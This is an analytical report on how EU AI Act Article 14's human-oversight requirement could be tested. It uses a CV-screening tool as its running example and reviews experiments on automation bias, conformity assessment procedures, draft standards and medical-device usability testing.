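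Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring example from Langer, Baum and Schlicker. The provider of a selection tool sets its own fairness standard, which requires each group's invitation rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. An overseer finds that the tool invites 30% of women and 40% of men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the tool has breached the standard. If the overseer accepts the result anyway, counting this as a missed error might seem natural.

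But suppose there were only ten women and ten men, and the tool invited three women and four men. The most even split of seven invitations is four and three, so every possible selection breaches the 80% rule. The overseer could reasonably dismiss the breach as a result of the small numbers.

With 1,000 women and 1,000 men, the same rates would almost never arise by chance. This would be a strong reason to investigate, but it would not show whether the selection was unfair. The overseer would still have to ask why the rates differed, for example whether more of the men met the requirements, and whether those requirements were justified.

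The provider's standard also does not determine what is lawful. Laux and Ruschemeier note that an overseer meant to protect applicants' fundamental rights must consider EU non-discrimination law, which has relied less on statistics and more on context and judicial intuition. The provider, the deployer and a court could therefore classify the same selection differently, so that an overseer's decision would count as a hit by one standard and a false alarm by another.

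Measurement is still possible. Langer, Baum and Schlicker argue that one has to choose a standard of unfairness before applying signal detection theory. The provider could show reviewers the results of many selections, some of which breach a stated rule, and measure how many breaches they notice. The trial would have to use whole batches of applicants, because a reviewer who sees one file at a time cannot see a difference between groups. The trial would test whether reviewers can detect breaches of that rule, but an authority could still reject the rule as a measure of fairness.

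### Why the override rate is not enough

The override rate is the share of all recommendations that reviewers reverse. It is easy to calculate from a log and requires no ground truth. In the first example, reviewers reversed 120 wrong and 192 correct recommendations out of 10,000, so the override rate is 3.12%.

Very different reviewers could produce the same override rate of 3.12%. If all 312 reversals had corrected errors, only 88 errors would remain. If the reviewers had picked 312 files at random without reading them, they would have corrected about 12 errors and added about 300, leaving 688.

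A change in the override rate is ambiguous. If overrides fall by half after an update, the tool may be making fewer errors, or reviewers may have stopped checking its recommendations. Setting a target for overrides would be worse, because reviewers could meet it by reversing recommendations at random.

The override rate is more useful with separate evidence of the tool's error rate. If 4% of recommendations are wrong and reviewers reverse only 0.5% of all recommendations, they can have caught at most 12.5% of the errors. The recruiter in the first section never reversed a ranking, and we can say that the recruiter's detection rate was zero only because someone had already identified the tool's errors.

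To estimate the detection rate from ordinary use, someone has to check a random sample of the files that reviewers confirmed as well as a sample of those they reversed. In the first example, 280 of the 9,688 confirmed recommendations were wrong, or about 2.9%, so a sample of 500 would contain about 14 missed errors. The checkers should not see the tool's recommendation until they have reached their own decision, since it could influence them as it did the reviewers.

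## What experiments show about overseers who have the required features

A design-based test would let the software firm skip such trials and samples. It assumes that reviewers who have suitable features will use them to catch errors. Researchers have tested that assumption many times, mostly without Article 14 in mind.

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, bills and guidance documents that called for such oversight. Some restricted decisions made without a human, some gave a human the final say, and some demanded "meaningful" oversight by people who could override the algorithm, understood it and did not rely on it too much. Green concluded that the vast majority of research suggested people could not reliably provide any of these kinds of oversight. He drew on other people's studies, most of which tested AI systems that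 are now very old. Later experiments have had more mixed results, which vary considerably by feature.

### Information about the system's limits

In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of telling people which types of item an AI often gets wrong. They gave each of 225 crowd workers one of three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite images or identifying birds. A third of the workers did the task alone, a third saw an AI's answers, and a third saw the answers plus a note on each item of a type the AI often got wrong, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". The researchers scripted the AI to give everyone who used it 8 wrong answers in 30, 7 of them on the types covered by the notes.

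Each job had two such types, making six in all. The notes significantly improved accuracy in only one, a pair of similar woodpeckers. There, people who saw only the AI's answer did worse than people with no AI, and the note prevented that drop in accuracy. Elsewhere, the notes mostly made people follow the AI more on the other items, where it was usually right. That can raise the total score even if people catch no more of the AI's errors. But the experiment had only about 25 people in each group and five items of each type, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

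Another option is to teach people about the weaknesses beforehand. An earlier study tried this with a language model and found that the teaching did not improve people's scores on exam questions they answered with the model's help. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, suspected that scores were the wrong measure, because someone can know that a model is weak on a question and still be unable to answer it. They showed 20 people 20 multiple-choice questions and asked whether they would use the model for each, then taught them its weak spots and asked again.

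Eighteen of the 20 participants became better at predicting when the model would fail. On questions about general facts, their accuracy rose from 13% to 87%. On machine learning questions it fell from 50% to 8%, apparently because people applied a lesson that didn't fit. The participants were doctoral students and their friends, and the study had no untaught comparison group.

An overseer's job includes correcting failures as well as predicting them. A CV reviewer who knows that the tool misreads career breaks may still lack the information to correct its mistakes.

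### Warnings about automation bias

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. In mid-2025 they diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

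Doctors given error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given recommendations that included errors. These scores average all six cases, but both groups received the same recommendations in three of them. If the groups did equally well on those three, the gap on the other three was about 23 percentage points. About 70% of participants chose to consult the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

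Every doctor had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped, and untrained doctors might have done worse. But the trained doctors still showed automation bias, and a sentence on a login screen is a much weaker measure than 20 hours of teaching. Green cites earlier research in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the system. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, describes clinicians following wrong advice on chest X-rays even when they had been told that the system was unreliable.

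A warning could also address the wrong problem. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at the United States Military Academy at West Point with the general public on an identification task. Participants gave their own answer, then saw the AI's answer and could switch. They switched to wrong advice at a rate of 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other. Both groups were significantly more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice. For overseers like these, a warning might mainly produce the overcorrection that Laux and Ruschemeier fear.

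### Explanations of the output

Explanations meant to help reviewers see why a recommendation is wrong can also make it more persuasive. In a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, summarised in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, whether those were right or wrong. People who saw explanations were no more accurate overall than people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. In signal detection terms, the explanations seem to have changed response bias but not sensitivity.

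The wider set of experiments up to 2023 also provided little evidence that explanations help. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. People working with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The difference was 0.23 standard deviations, which is usually considered small. Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence had a significant effect.

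Relative skill mattered much more. The combination beat both people and the AI when people were the better of the two, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI's own. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with the hotel reviews and the birds. The AI was right 73% of the time on both. On hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept every AI answer. On birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to distrust the AI. If so, recruiters are likely to be bad at correcting a screening tool that outperforms them.

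The same researchers have since built an updating version of the analysis, in which AI agents find the studies and extract the data. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier set. Human-AI combinations again outperformed people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35. This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone.

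That newer finding is encouraging, but it does not show that explanations help people catch errors. Someone who accepts more of an accurate AI's advice will also do better than someone working alone. The experiments with explanations may also have differed from the others in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat the association as a hypothesis to test in controlled experiments.

The kind of explanation probably affects how much reviewers over-rely on a tool. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI systems that check software, reviews the research on people and reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. If the CV tool rejects an applicant and gives "no driving licence found" as the reason, the reviewer can check that by looking at one line of the CV. If the reason is "overall fit: low", she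 has to assess the applicant from scratch. Both explanations would pass a checklist that only requires the tool to display reasons.

### Freedom to override

People in these experiments were free to reject the AI's answer, but many accepted wrong answers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the best-known example, a study by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. Beside each image, they saw a rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten of these ratings were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

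| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly with a correct suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced readers got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. Experts did better in a later study of brain scans. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* had nine readers assess 20 scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23.3% of ratings, down from 63.3% without AI. For very experienced readers, the share was 63.3% both with and without AI. Each figure is based on only 30 ratings, but the difference is large. All the readers had the same software and were equally free to disagree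 with it, so the deployer's choice of overseer can matter as much as the system the provider supplies.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues' *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025) is the experiment that most closely resembles the supermarket chain's office. Its 528 participants, recruited online in the United States, had four minutes per job to read five CVs and pick three people to interview. Four of the candidates were qualified, two of them White and two from another racial group, and the fifth was an unqualified decoy. Any shortlist without the decoy therefore had two candidates from one group and one from the other.

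For high-status jobs, 49% of shortlists leaned White when there was no AI. This rose to 90% when a simulated AI recommended only the White candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only the others. Human review removed some of this extreme bias but none of a subtler one. When the AI favoured White candidates about 74% of the time, 75% of shortlists leaned White. The AI influenced even participants who said its recommendations were poor. The qualified candidates were about equally good, so no single shortlist was an error, and a reviewer who saw only a few jobs would have had trouble noticing the pattern.

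The effort an override takes also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, and those with more favourable attitudes to AI also corrected fewer. If the CV tool confirms a rejection with one click but asks for a written reason to reverse it, the override works, but the extra effort discourages people from using it.

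In actual use, people who can override an algorithm sometimes catch its mistakes, but their overrides can also have bad results. Green reports that American judges often overrode algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial, which inflated detention rates, and that they were often harsher on Black defendants than on White defendants with the same risk score. But he also cites an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors.

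### Professionals with a warning, an explanation and a free choice

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a study from the European Commission's research centre, came close to testing overseers with all the required features. The participants were 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much borrowed money to pay back.

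About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that did not use gender or nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both, strongly favouring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The screen broke each grade down by characteristic, so professionals could see when an applicant gained points for being male. The researchers also told the generic-AI group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate, and told the fair-AI group that relying on it would not.

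The professionals followed the two AIs equally often. Those who decided alone favoured women, while those who used the generic AI favoured men. The bias affected their choices even though they knew about it and saw it on the screen. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) took this as a sign that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

The overseers often overrode the AI, however, partly to suit their own preferences. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by following either AI completely. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, although the AI's discrimination still affected the overseers' choices.

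The result is harder to interpret because the professionals were paid according to how well the applicants performed or how much they repaid, and earned nothing for being fair. In the follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 volunteers, participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override. The experiment may therefore show how overseers behave when preventing discrimination isn't part of their job. The supermarket chain could easily create the same situation by rewarding its reviewers for filling vacancies quickly.

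### Designs that made a difference

Having people decide before they see the AI's answer is one of the more promising changes. *Trusting the Tool* lists it among the techniques that reduce over-reliance.

Suppose the tool is wrong on 400 of 10,000 files, and a reviewer working alone is right 85% of the time, whether or not the tool is. She will disagree with the tool on 340 of its errors, but also on 1,440 files where it is right and she is wrong. If she always keeps her own answer, 1,500 decisions will be wrong, compared with 400 if she always accepts the tool's. Deciding first narrows the search for the tool's errors, because 85% of them are among the 1,780 disputed files, but it doesn't tell her which answer to trust. The chain could have a second reviewer examine those files carefully.

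That would also divide up the work, which was associated with better results in *AutoAnalysis*, although again this is only a correlation. But deciding first takes time, so it would be useless with only eight seconds per file.

Other designs divide one large judgement into several smaller ones. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compares showing people an AI's two best answers with giving them parts of the problem to solve without seeing its answers. On questions the AI got right, seeing the two answers raised accuracy by 17.4 percentage points over people with no help. On questions it got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which could have been chance. Dividing the task did not produce this imbalance, but on questions the AI got right, it left people 25.1 points below those who saw the two answers and about 8 points below those with no help. On questions the AI got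 wrong, the two methods did not differ significantly. Dividing the task therefore avoided over-reliance on the AI but did not clearly help people catch more of its errors.

*Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) had people go through the AI's reasoning one step at a time. This helped on difficult tasks where the AI's advice was misleading. But people who made a mistake at one of the steps sometimes then rejected good advice, and the extra mental load may have reduced the benefit.

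Wilson and colleagues had some reviewers take an implicit association test before the screening task instead of after it. The test measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status, and employers use similar tests in bias training. Taking it first shifted choices away from the usual stereotypes by about 13 percentage points, although none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

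The interventions that succeeded most clearly were the note about woodpeckers and the extra practice targets with feedback, which helped students find rare letters in the experiment by Becker and colleagues. Both directed attention to a particular kind of item. A comparable design for the CV tool would flag an applicant's career break when the reviewer opens the file, which is more specific than a statement in the manual that the tool makes mistakes.

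### From the laboratory to the recruitment office

Some features of these experiments probably make overseers look worse than they are. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used crowd workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. The four that found no bias all used experts on tasks that suited their work, and three other studies that used experts in this way found much weaker evidence of bias. Crowd workers are paid by the task and have little reason to check carefully, while a recruiter has more reason because she has to work with the people she selects.

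The error rates probably have the opposite effect. The AI was wrong on 27% of the items in Cabrera's experiment, 30% of the last 40 mammograms, and half of the cases seen by the doctors with the flawed set. The chain's reviewers would face errors in only 4% of files, and people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. The sessions were also short, lasting about 15 minutes for Cabrera's crowd workers and 25 for Wilson's participants, so they cannot show whether a reviewer would learn the tool's quirks over six months or stop looking for them.

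The AI systems are a further problem, because several were scripted, and the exam questions and the doctors' cases involved GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are far behind the models a provider could use today. Better models make fewer errors, but the remaining ones may be harder to spot. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the plausible but untested concern that fluent, confident text makes automation bias more likely. But the two analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues found much the same pattern for older and generative AI, which suggests that people's difficulties in overseeing AI are not disappearing as the technology improves.

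Averages are a poor guide to any one product, though. In *AutoAnalysis*, more than 90% of the variation between results reflected real differences between the experiments rather than chance. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, notes that even the effect of time pressure may depend on the task or the context. The review for sonographers warns that no comparable experiment has exposed sonographers to deliberately wrong suggestions during live scanning, so applying the results from mammography to ultrasound is an extrapolation. Applying them to job applications is a much greater extrapolation.

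The presence of a feature is therefore weak evidence that overseers will catch errors. The same override worked for expert readers of brain scans but not for novices, and the same kind of note helped in the woodpecker task but had no measurable effect in the hotel-review task. The general tendencies carry over to other settings better than the numbers do. Wrong advice sways people, but expertise, reasons that are quick to check and corrections that take little effort seem to help them resist it. The software firm could cite this research to justify showing the relevant line of the CV beside each recommendation, but it would have to test its reviewers before claiming that they catch 80% of the tool's errors.

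## What each reading demands in the conformity assessment

During the conformity assessment, the firm has to claim in writing for the first time that people can effectively oversee its tool. The three tests would lead it to write very different documents. How likely anyone is to challenge those documents before the sale depends on the kind of system.

### Who carries out the assessment

The provider of a CV-screening tool assesses the tool's compliance itself. Article 43(2) requires providers of systems in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which cover every area except biometrics, to follow an "internal control" procedure (Springlex, 2024, an online copy of the Act). This procedure does not involve a notified body, an independent organisation that national authorities have approved to assess products.

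According to Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* (2024), the firm verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It examines the technical documentation to assess whether the tool meets the requirements, including Article 14. Finally, it verifies that the design process and the post-market monitoring match the documentation. It can then sign a declaration of conformity and apply the CE marking.

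None of these steps expressly requires the firm to watch anyone use the tool, so the assessment depends on what is in the file. The first outsider to read the file may be a market surveillance official, years after the sale.

Biometric systems can face more scrutiny. Under Article 43(1) (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43*), a provider that has applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications may choose between internal control and a notified body. If these do not exist, or the provider has not fully applied them, it must use a notified body under Annex VII. So until a standard on oversight gives a presumption of conformity, the company that sells the stadium its face-matching cameras needs a notified body. If police or immigration authorities will use the system, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

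Under Annex VII, the notified body can require more evidence or further tests, and if the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself. A notified body that doubted whether guards could recognise false matches could ask for a test in which guards try to do so. Nobody has these powers over the CV tool before it goes on sale.

AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, goes through the assessment that the product's own law prescribes. The EU rewrote this part of Article 43 in 2026. That assessment includes the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, and the power to demand further tests also applies. Some product laws let manufacturers assess themselves if they follow harmonised standards. A manufacturer may use that option for a high-risk AI system only if it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the requirements in Articles 8 to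 15. The product route still applies if the product also has a use listed in Annex III.

The amendment did not change the rules for Annex III systems in Article 43(1) and (2), or Annexes IV, VI and VII. It made the Commission's AI Office responsible for some assessments by notified bodies, such as that of a face-recognition system that runs on a general-purpose AI model from the same company. The Commission must still entrust the work to a notified body.

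### What the file must contain on oversight

Annex IV requires the provider's technical documentation to contain an "assessment of the human oversight measures needed" under Article 14, covering the technical measures that help deployers interpret the output. The documentation must also describe the testing procedures, the metrics for accuracy and for compliance with other relevant requirements, and the risk management system. Test reports must be dated and signed.

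The firm has to explain why its tool needs these measures, because a list of features alone would not be an assessment. It might say, for instance, that the screen shows the dates of each job beside the recommendation because the tool sometimes misreads career breaks.

It is less clear whether the firm also has to show that the dates help. A trial with reviewers would clearly fit in Annex IV, since the metrics are not limited to accuracy, but the annex does not expressly require one. Article 11 strengthens the case for a trial, because the provider must write the file to "demonstrate that the high-risk AI system complies". The firm's lawyers would reply that this argument assumes Article 14 requires more than suitable features. If it requires only those, showing that the system has them demonstrates compliance.

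Small and medium-sized companies, and slightly larger ones, may simplify the Annex IV information they supply. Under the 2026 amendment, the Commission must create a form for this, and notified bodies must accept it. The form's layout could matter a good deal in practice, because a small firm might fill in a box labelled "oversight measures" by just listing controls such as buttons, but would have to look for evidence if there were a box for "evidence that overseers can use them".

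### Three files for the same tool

Suppose the firm applies the design-based test. The oversight part of its file contains screenshots of the reversal button and the display of reasons, along with the warning about automation bias, the training slides and an instruction to allow two minutes per CV. A table matches each feature to one of the five abilities in paragraph 4. The engineers add a log showing that the button worked in all 1,000 attempts.

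An assessor could refute parts of this file. For example, the button might change the recommendation on the screen while the supermarket chain's email system still sends the rejection. The Polish version might lack the warning, or the sales brochure might promise eight seconds per CV. A strict assessor could also challenge the firm's reasoning by pointing out that reviewers cannot quickly check a reason such as "overall fit: low".

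But the assessor could not refute the claim that reviewers will notice wrong recommendations, because the file does not contain that claim in a checkable form. The firm states that training "enables reviewers to understand the tool's limitations", but the slides don't show whether this is true.

For the performance test, the firm keeps all of this and adds a trial. Suppose it recruits 25 people who screen CVs for retailers and gives each of them 50 files to review at the recommended pace. In each set of 50, two of the tool's recommendations are wrong, with errors of a kind it has made before. The firm decides beforehand that the reviewers must catch at least 45 of the 50 errors and wrongly override no more than 24 of the 1,200 correct recommendations. They catch 45 and wrongly override 18. The tool alone would have left 50 errors. With the reviewers there are 23, made up of the 5 they missed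 and the 18 correct recommendations they overrode.

The main advantage of this file is that the assessor can challenge it much more easily. The assessor can recount the results, check that the firm tested the version it is selling, and ask when it set the pass marks. If most customers use temporary staff but the trial used recruiters with ten years' experience, the assessor can reject the sample. An assessor with the budget could also repeat the trial.

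The assessor would still have no official figure to support an argument that a pass mark of 45 out of 50 is too low. The trial also could not show that the chain will actually allow two minutes per CV.

Under the outcome-based test, the firm has to show that reviewers catch errors in use, but no customer has used the tool by the time of the assessment. The firm can only forecast, for example, that reviewers will catch 80% of errors in the first year, and explain how it will check this. An assessor could find faults in the plan for checking. For instance, if the log overwrites the tool's recommendation whenever a reviewer reverses it, nobody will be able to calculate the detection rate later. But the assessor could not confirm or refute the forecast itself.

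### What could stand in for results from use

The outcome-based test is circular as a condition of sale because it requires evidence from use, which normally follows the sale. This is a good reason to doubt that Article 14 makes initial compliance depend on outcomes.

A supporter of the outcome-based test could answer that Article 14(1) covers the whole period of use, so the first assessment might be provisional and later results could disprove it. Outcomes would then matter after sale, but the provider would still need other evidence for the first assessment.

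The closest substitute is a pilot under Article 60, which allows providers to test Annex III systems in real-world conditions before sale, alone or with a future deployer. The 2026 amendment extended this to AI in many regulated products. The firm could test its tool in the chain's recruitment office, with a second team checking a sample of the decisions. The market surveillance authority must approve the plan, participants must generally give informed consent, and people must be able to reverse or disregard the tool's output. The test may last up to six months and can be extended once for another six.

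A pilot would show how reviewers perform with real applicants, a real workload and a real manager. It would also have weaknesses that the trial does not have. The chain that volunteers for it may be more careful than later customers, and its reviewers know that someone is checking their work. If many applicants refuse to take part, the remaining CVs may not be typical.

The firm could run the pilot in a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which an authority supervises the development and testing of new AI systems. Under the amendment, every Member State must have access to a working sandbox by 2 August 2027. If a country waits until that date, a firm there will have four months before Article 14 applies to hiring tools, which is less time than one full-length pilot takes.

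A provider with an older version on the market already has some results from customers' use of it. These results are useful evidence if the new version makes similar errors and shows reviewers a similar screen. More providers will be in this position over time, because they have to repeat the conformity assessment whenever they substantially modify a system. A provider that reports only screenshots at the repeat assessment would have to explain why it left out its customers' results.

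### Checklists, trials and what they cost

An assessor who relies on the file with the screenshots may pass oversight that does not work, which is the risk Langer and colleagues see in checklists. The file with the trial reduces that risk but costs more.

The reviewers' time is a small part of the cost. In the trial above, 25 people spend 100 minutes each, about 42 hours in total, or roughly one person's working week. The firm pays more for someone who can design the trial and analyse the results, for files with known correct answers, and for repeating the work when the tool changes. Langer and colleagues worry particularly about small businesses without compliance departments, which may hesitate to adopt AI at all if they cannot tell what the law requires.

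They also expect that reliable conclusions will often take several studies, and perhaps pooled analyses of many. This is true of general questions, such as which kind of explanation helps overseers most. A provider preparing its file has the narrower question of whether reviewers can catch errors on this particular screen, and one decent trial can do much to answer it. Several small providers of similar tools could also share the cost of a set of test files.

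Langer and colleagues propose combining the two methods but don't specify when a checklist is clear enough. One answer would be to divide the requirements in Article 14(4). A checklist would be enough for the override and the stop button, while the provider would need evidence from people for understanding, interpretation and awareness of automation bias. The amount of evidence could then depend on the risk, since Langer and colleagues expect the necessary level of oversight to vary with the application.

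The guide to Article 14 from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, is a mixture of this kind, though most of it concerns features and organisation. AESIA (2025) developed it with companies and authorities in Spain's pilot sandbox. It is not legally binding, and AESIA planned to update it after the 2026 amendment. The guide recommends an interface that both technical and non-technical staff can understand, explanations in suitable language, a governance structure and training. Its examples are a system for granting social aid and a smart insulin pump. For the pump, it says doctors should receive enough information about the doses to ensure that they are having the right medical effect.

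AESIA goes further by recommending that training include an evaluation to ensure that people have absorbed it. To counter automation bias, it also recommends that the system include "a forced error mode" to test users' judgement and possible overconfidence. In the CV tool, this might mean showing an occasional wrong recommendation and recording whether the reviewer objects, then correcting it before it affects a real applicant.

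This resembles the planted weapons that airport screeners see, and it could produce a detection rate. But a forced error mode is also a design feature, so a provider could build it, mark the measure as done and leave the testing to the supermarket chain. The file would then show that the reviewers can be tested, but not how well they perform. AESIA's advice would support a performance test only if the provider itself used the mode before sale and reported the results.

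### The draft standard on human oversight

A technical standard could make this choice for most providers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists human oversight among the ten areas covered by its request to the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. The *Draft Standardisation Request*, an earlier draft of that request, dates from December 2022, well before the Act became law.

AESIA's guide refers to the draft standard prEN 18229-1, which covered logging, transparency and human oversight when the guide was written. CEN's catalogue entry for that draft, *AI trustworthiness framework*, now includes only logging of these three topics. According to BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, human oversight now has its own draft, prEN 18229-3, which is primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service.

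DIN, the German standards institute, published this draft on 7 August 2026 and accepted public comments until 7 October (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). The text costs €105.20 or more, and the table of contents is free.

Most of the headings in DIN's table of contents concern features and arrangements. Some clauses cover retrospective review, alerts, continuous monitoring, and functions that let people disregard, override or reverse an output. Others cover overload, the time available to react, and limits on the residual risk when a provider leaves a measure to the deployer. For remote biometric identification, the draft has a clause on keeping the reviewers independent, which could address the risk that two guards make the same mistake.

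The most important heading here is "Testing for automation bias". It comes right after a clause on awareness of automation bias, which suggests that the drafters did not think a warning was enough. The heading does not specify who must test whom. The provider might have to observe representative users before sale, or it might only have to give deployers a way to test their own staff, as with AESIA's forced errors.

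Even a mandatory test before sale would have to count correct outputs that reviewers override as well as errors they miss. Otherwise, a provider could pass by making its reviewers suspicious of every output.

A final oversight standard seems unlikely before the spring of 2027. Its drafters still have to deal with the comments before they can complete the process that CEN's quality management standard has been through. CEN closed the formal vote on that standard on 11 June 2026 (CEN, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026), and it entered into force on 14 October (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, 2026).

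The related draft on risk management, prEN 18228, will matter too, since a provider has to justify the errors that remain after human review. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the drafters finished a version in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before the public enquiry. An international draft on human oversight, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), offers guidance but does not by itself create a presumption of conformity under the Act.

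### How a standard could settle the question

Under Article 40, a system that follows a standard is presumed to meet the Act's requirements, as far as the standard covers them, once the Commission has cited that standard in the EU's Official Journal. Publication by CEN alone does not create the presumption. According to the Commission, each cited standard will have an annex that matches its clauses to the Act. The draft standard on oversight already has one.

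If the annex matches the draft's clauses to the whole of Article 14, including the words "effectively overseen", most providers will do only what the clause on automation bias requires, whatever the correct reading of Article 14 may be. They will run trials with users if the clause requires them, or just build a forced error mode if that is all it requires. Either way, the provider's file will be fairly simple, listing the standard and showing that the provider followed each clause.

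Harmonised standards are voluntary, so a provider may ignore the standard. It would then have to show in some other way that its tool complies, which few compliance departments will choose to do. For biometric systems, the provider would also have to go to a notified body.

The presumption is not absolute. If reviewers using a certified or self-assessed tool missed nearly every error, an authority could still try to show that people cannot effectively oversee it. Article 79 lists shortcomings in a harmonised standard as a possible reason for non-compliance. The Commission can also decline to cite a standard, or cite it with restrictions. The Court of Justice could decide that Article 14 requires more than the standard does, since CEN cannot amend the Act. But such a case could take years to reach the court, and providers would follow the standard in the meantime.

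JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC that writes these standards, therefore largely decides whether the conformity assessment requires a trial or a feature. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, received a complaint that the public cannot see the agendas and minutes of the committee or its working groups. In her inquiry, she noted that harmonised standards are part of EU law and may affect fundamental rights. The Court of Justice has recognised an overriding public interest in disclosing finished standards, but has not taken a position on disclosing the documents from the drafting process.

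The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November 2026, concerns the organisations writing the standards. The Ombudsman also asked whether the Commission would consider replacing deficient standards with its own common specifications. The Commission told the complainant that data protection and copyright prevented it from sharing the minutes widely. Access to the minutes would be particularly useful for Article 14 because they might show whether anyone proposed a minimum detection rate, who opposed it, and whether the objection was about science or cost.

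Commission guidelines could settle the same question more openly. Article 96 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, and a 2026 amendment extended this duty to the deployer's obligations in Article 26. The amendment sets a deadline of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on combining the Act with product laws, but none for those on Articles 8 to 15, which the Commission had apparently not issued by early December 2026. A sentence in the guidelines on whether providers need evidence from real users would influence both the authorities and the committee, although the guidelines would not create a presumption of conformity.

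### The precedent of medical devices

Medical device manufacturers have already faced a similar problem. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires them to reduce the risk of use errors and to consider the knowledge, experience and training of the intended users. Like Article 14, it sets no threshold for how well those users must perform. Manufacturers generally use IEC 62366-1, an international standard on designing devices that people can use safely.

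Under this standard, a manufacturer describes the intended users and the place of use, then works out which mistakes in using the interface could cause harm. It tests early designs and improves them. Finally, it runs a summative evaluation to obtain objective evidence that people can use the interface safely, usually by watching representative users carry out the critical tasks. For an infusion pump, nurses might program doses in a simulated ward, with alarms sounding and a colleague interrupting, while observers record every wrong entry and ask the nurses afterwards what misled them.

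The CV tool could go through the same steps. The firm would identify dangerous situations, such as a misread career break, and watch recruiters handle them at the recommended pace. If several recruiters missed the error because the job dates were on a second screen, the firm would move the dates and test again.

Such a test is better at finding faults than at measuring a detection rate. The US Food and Drug Administration recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. If a flaw in the screen affects one user in ten, the chance that it will affect at least one of 15 participants is 1 − 0.9^15, or about 79%. A test of this size can help improve the screen, but it is too small to estimate precisely how often reviewers will fail. The manufacturer does not need a precise estimate, because it examines the cause of each serious mistake and judges whether the remaining risk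 is acceptable.

This may be a reasonable model for lower-risk systems under Article 14. It costs less than a trial with a statistical pass mark but still requires the provider to watch people work. It would not satisfy an authority that wanted proof of an 80% detection rate.

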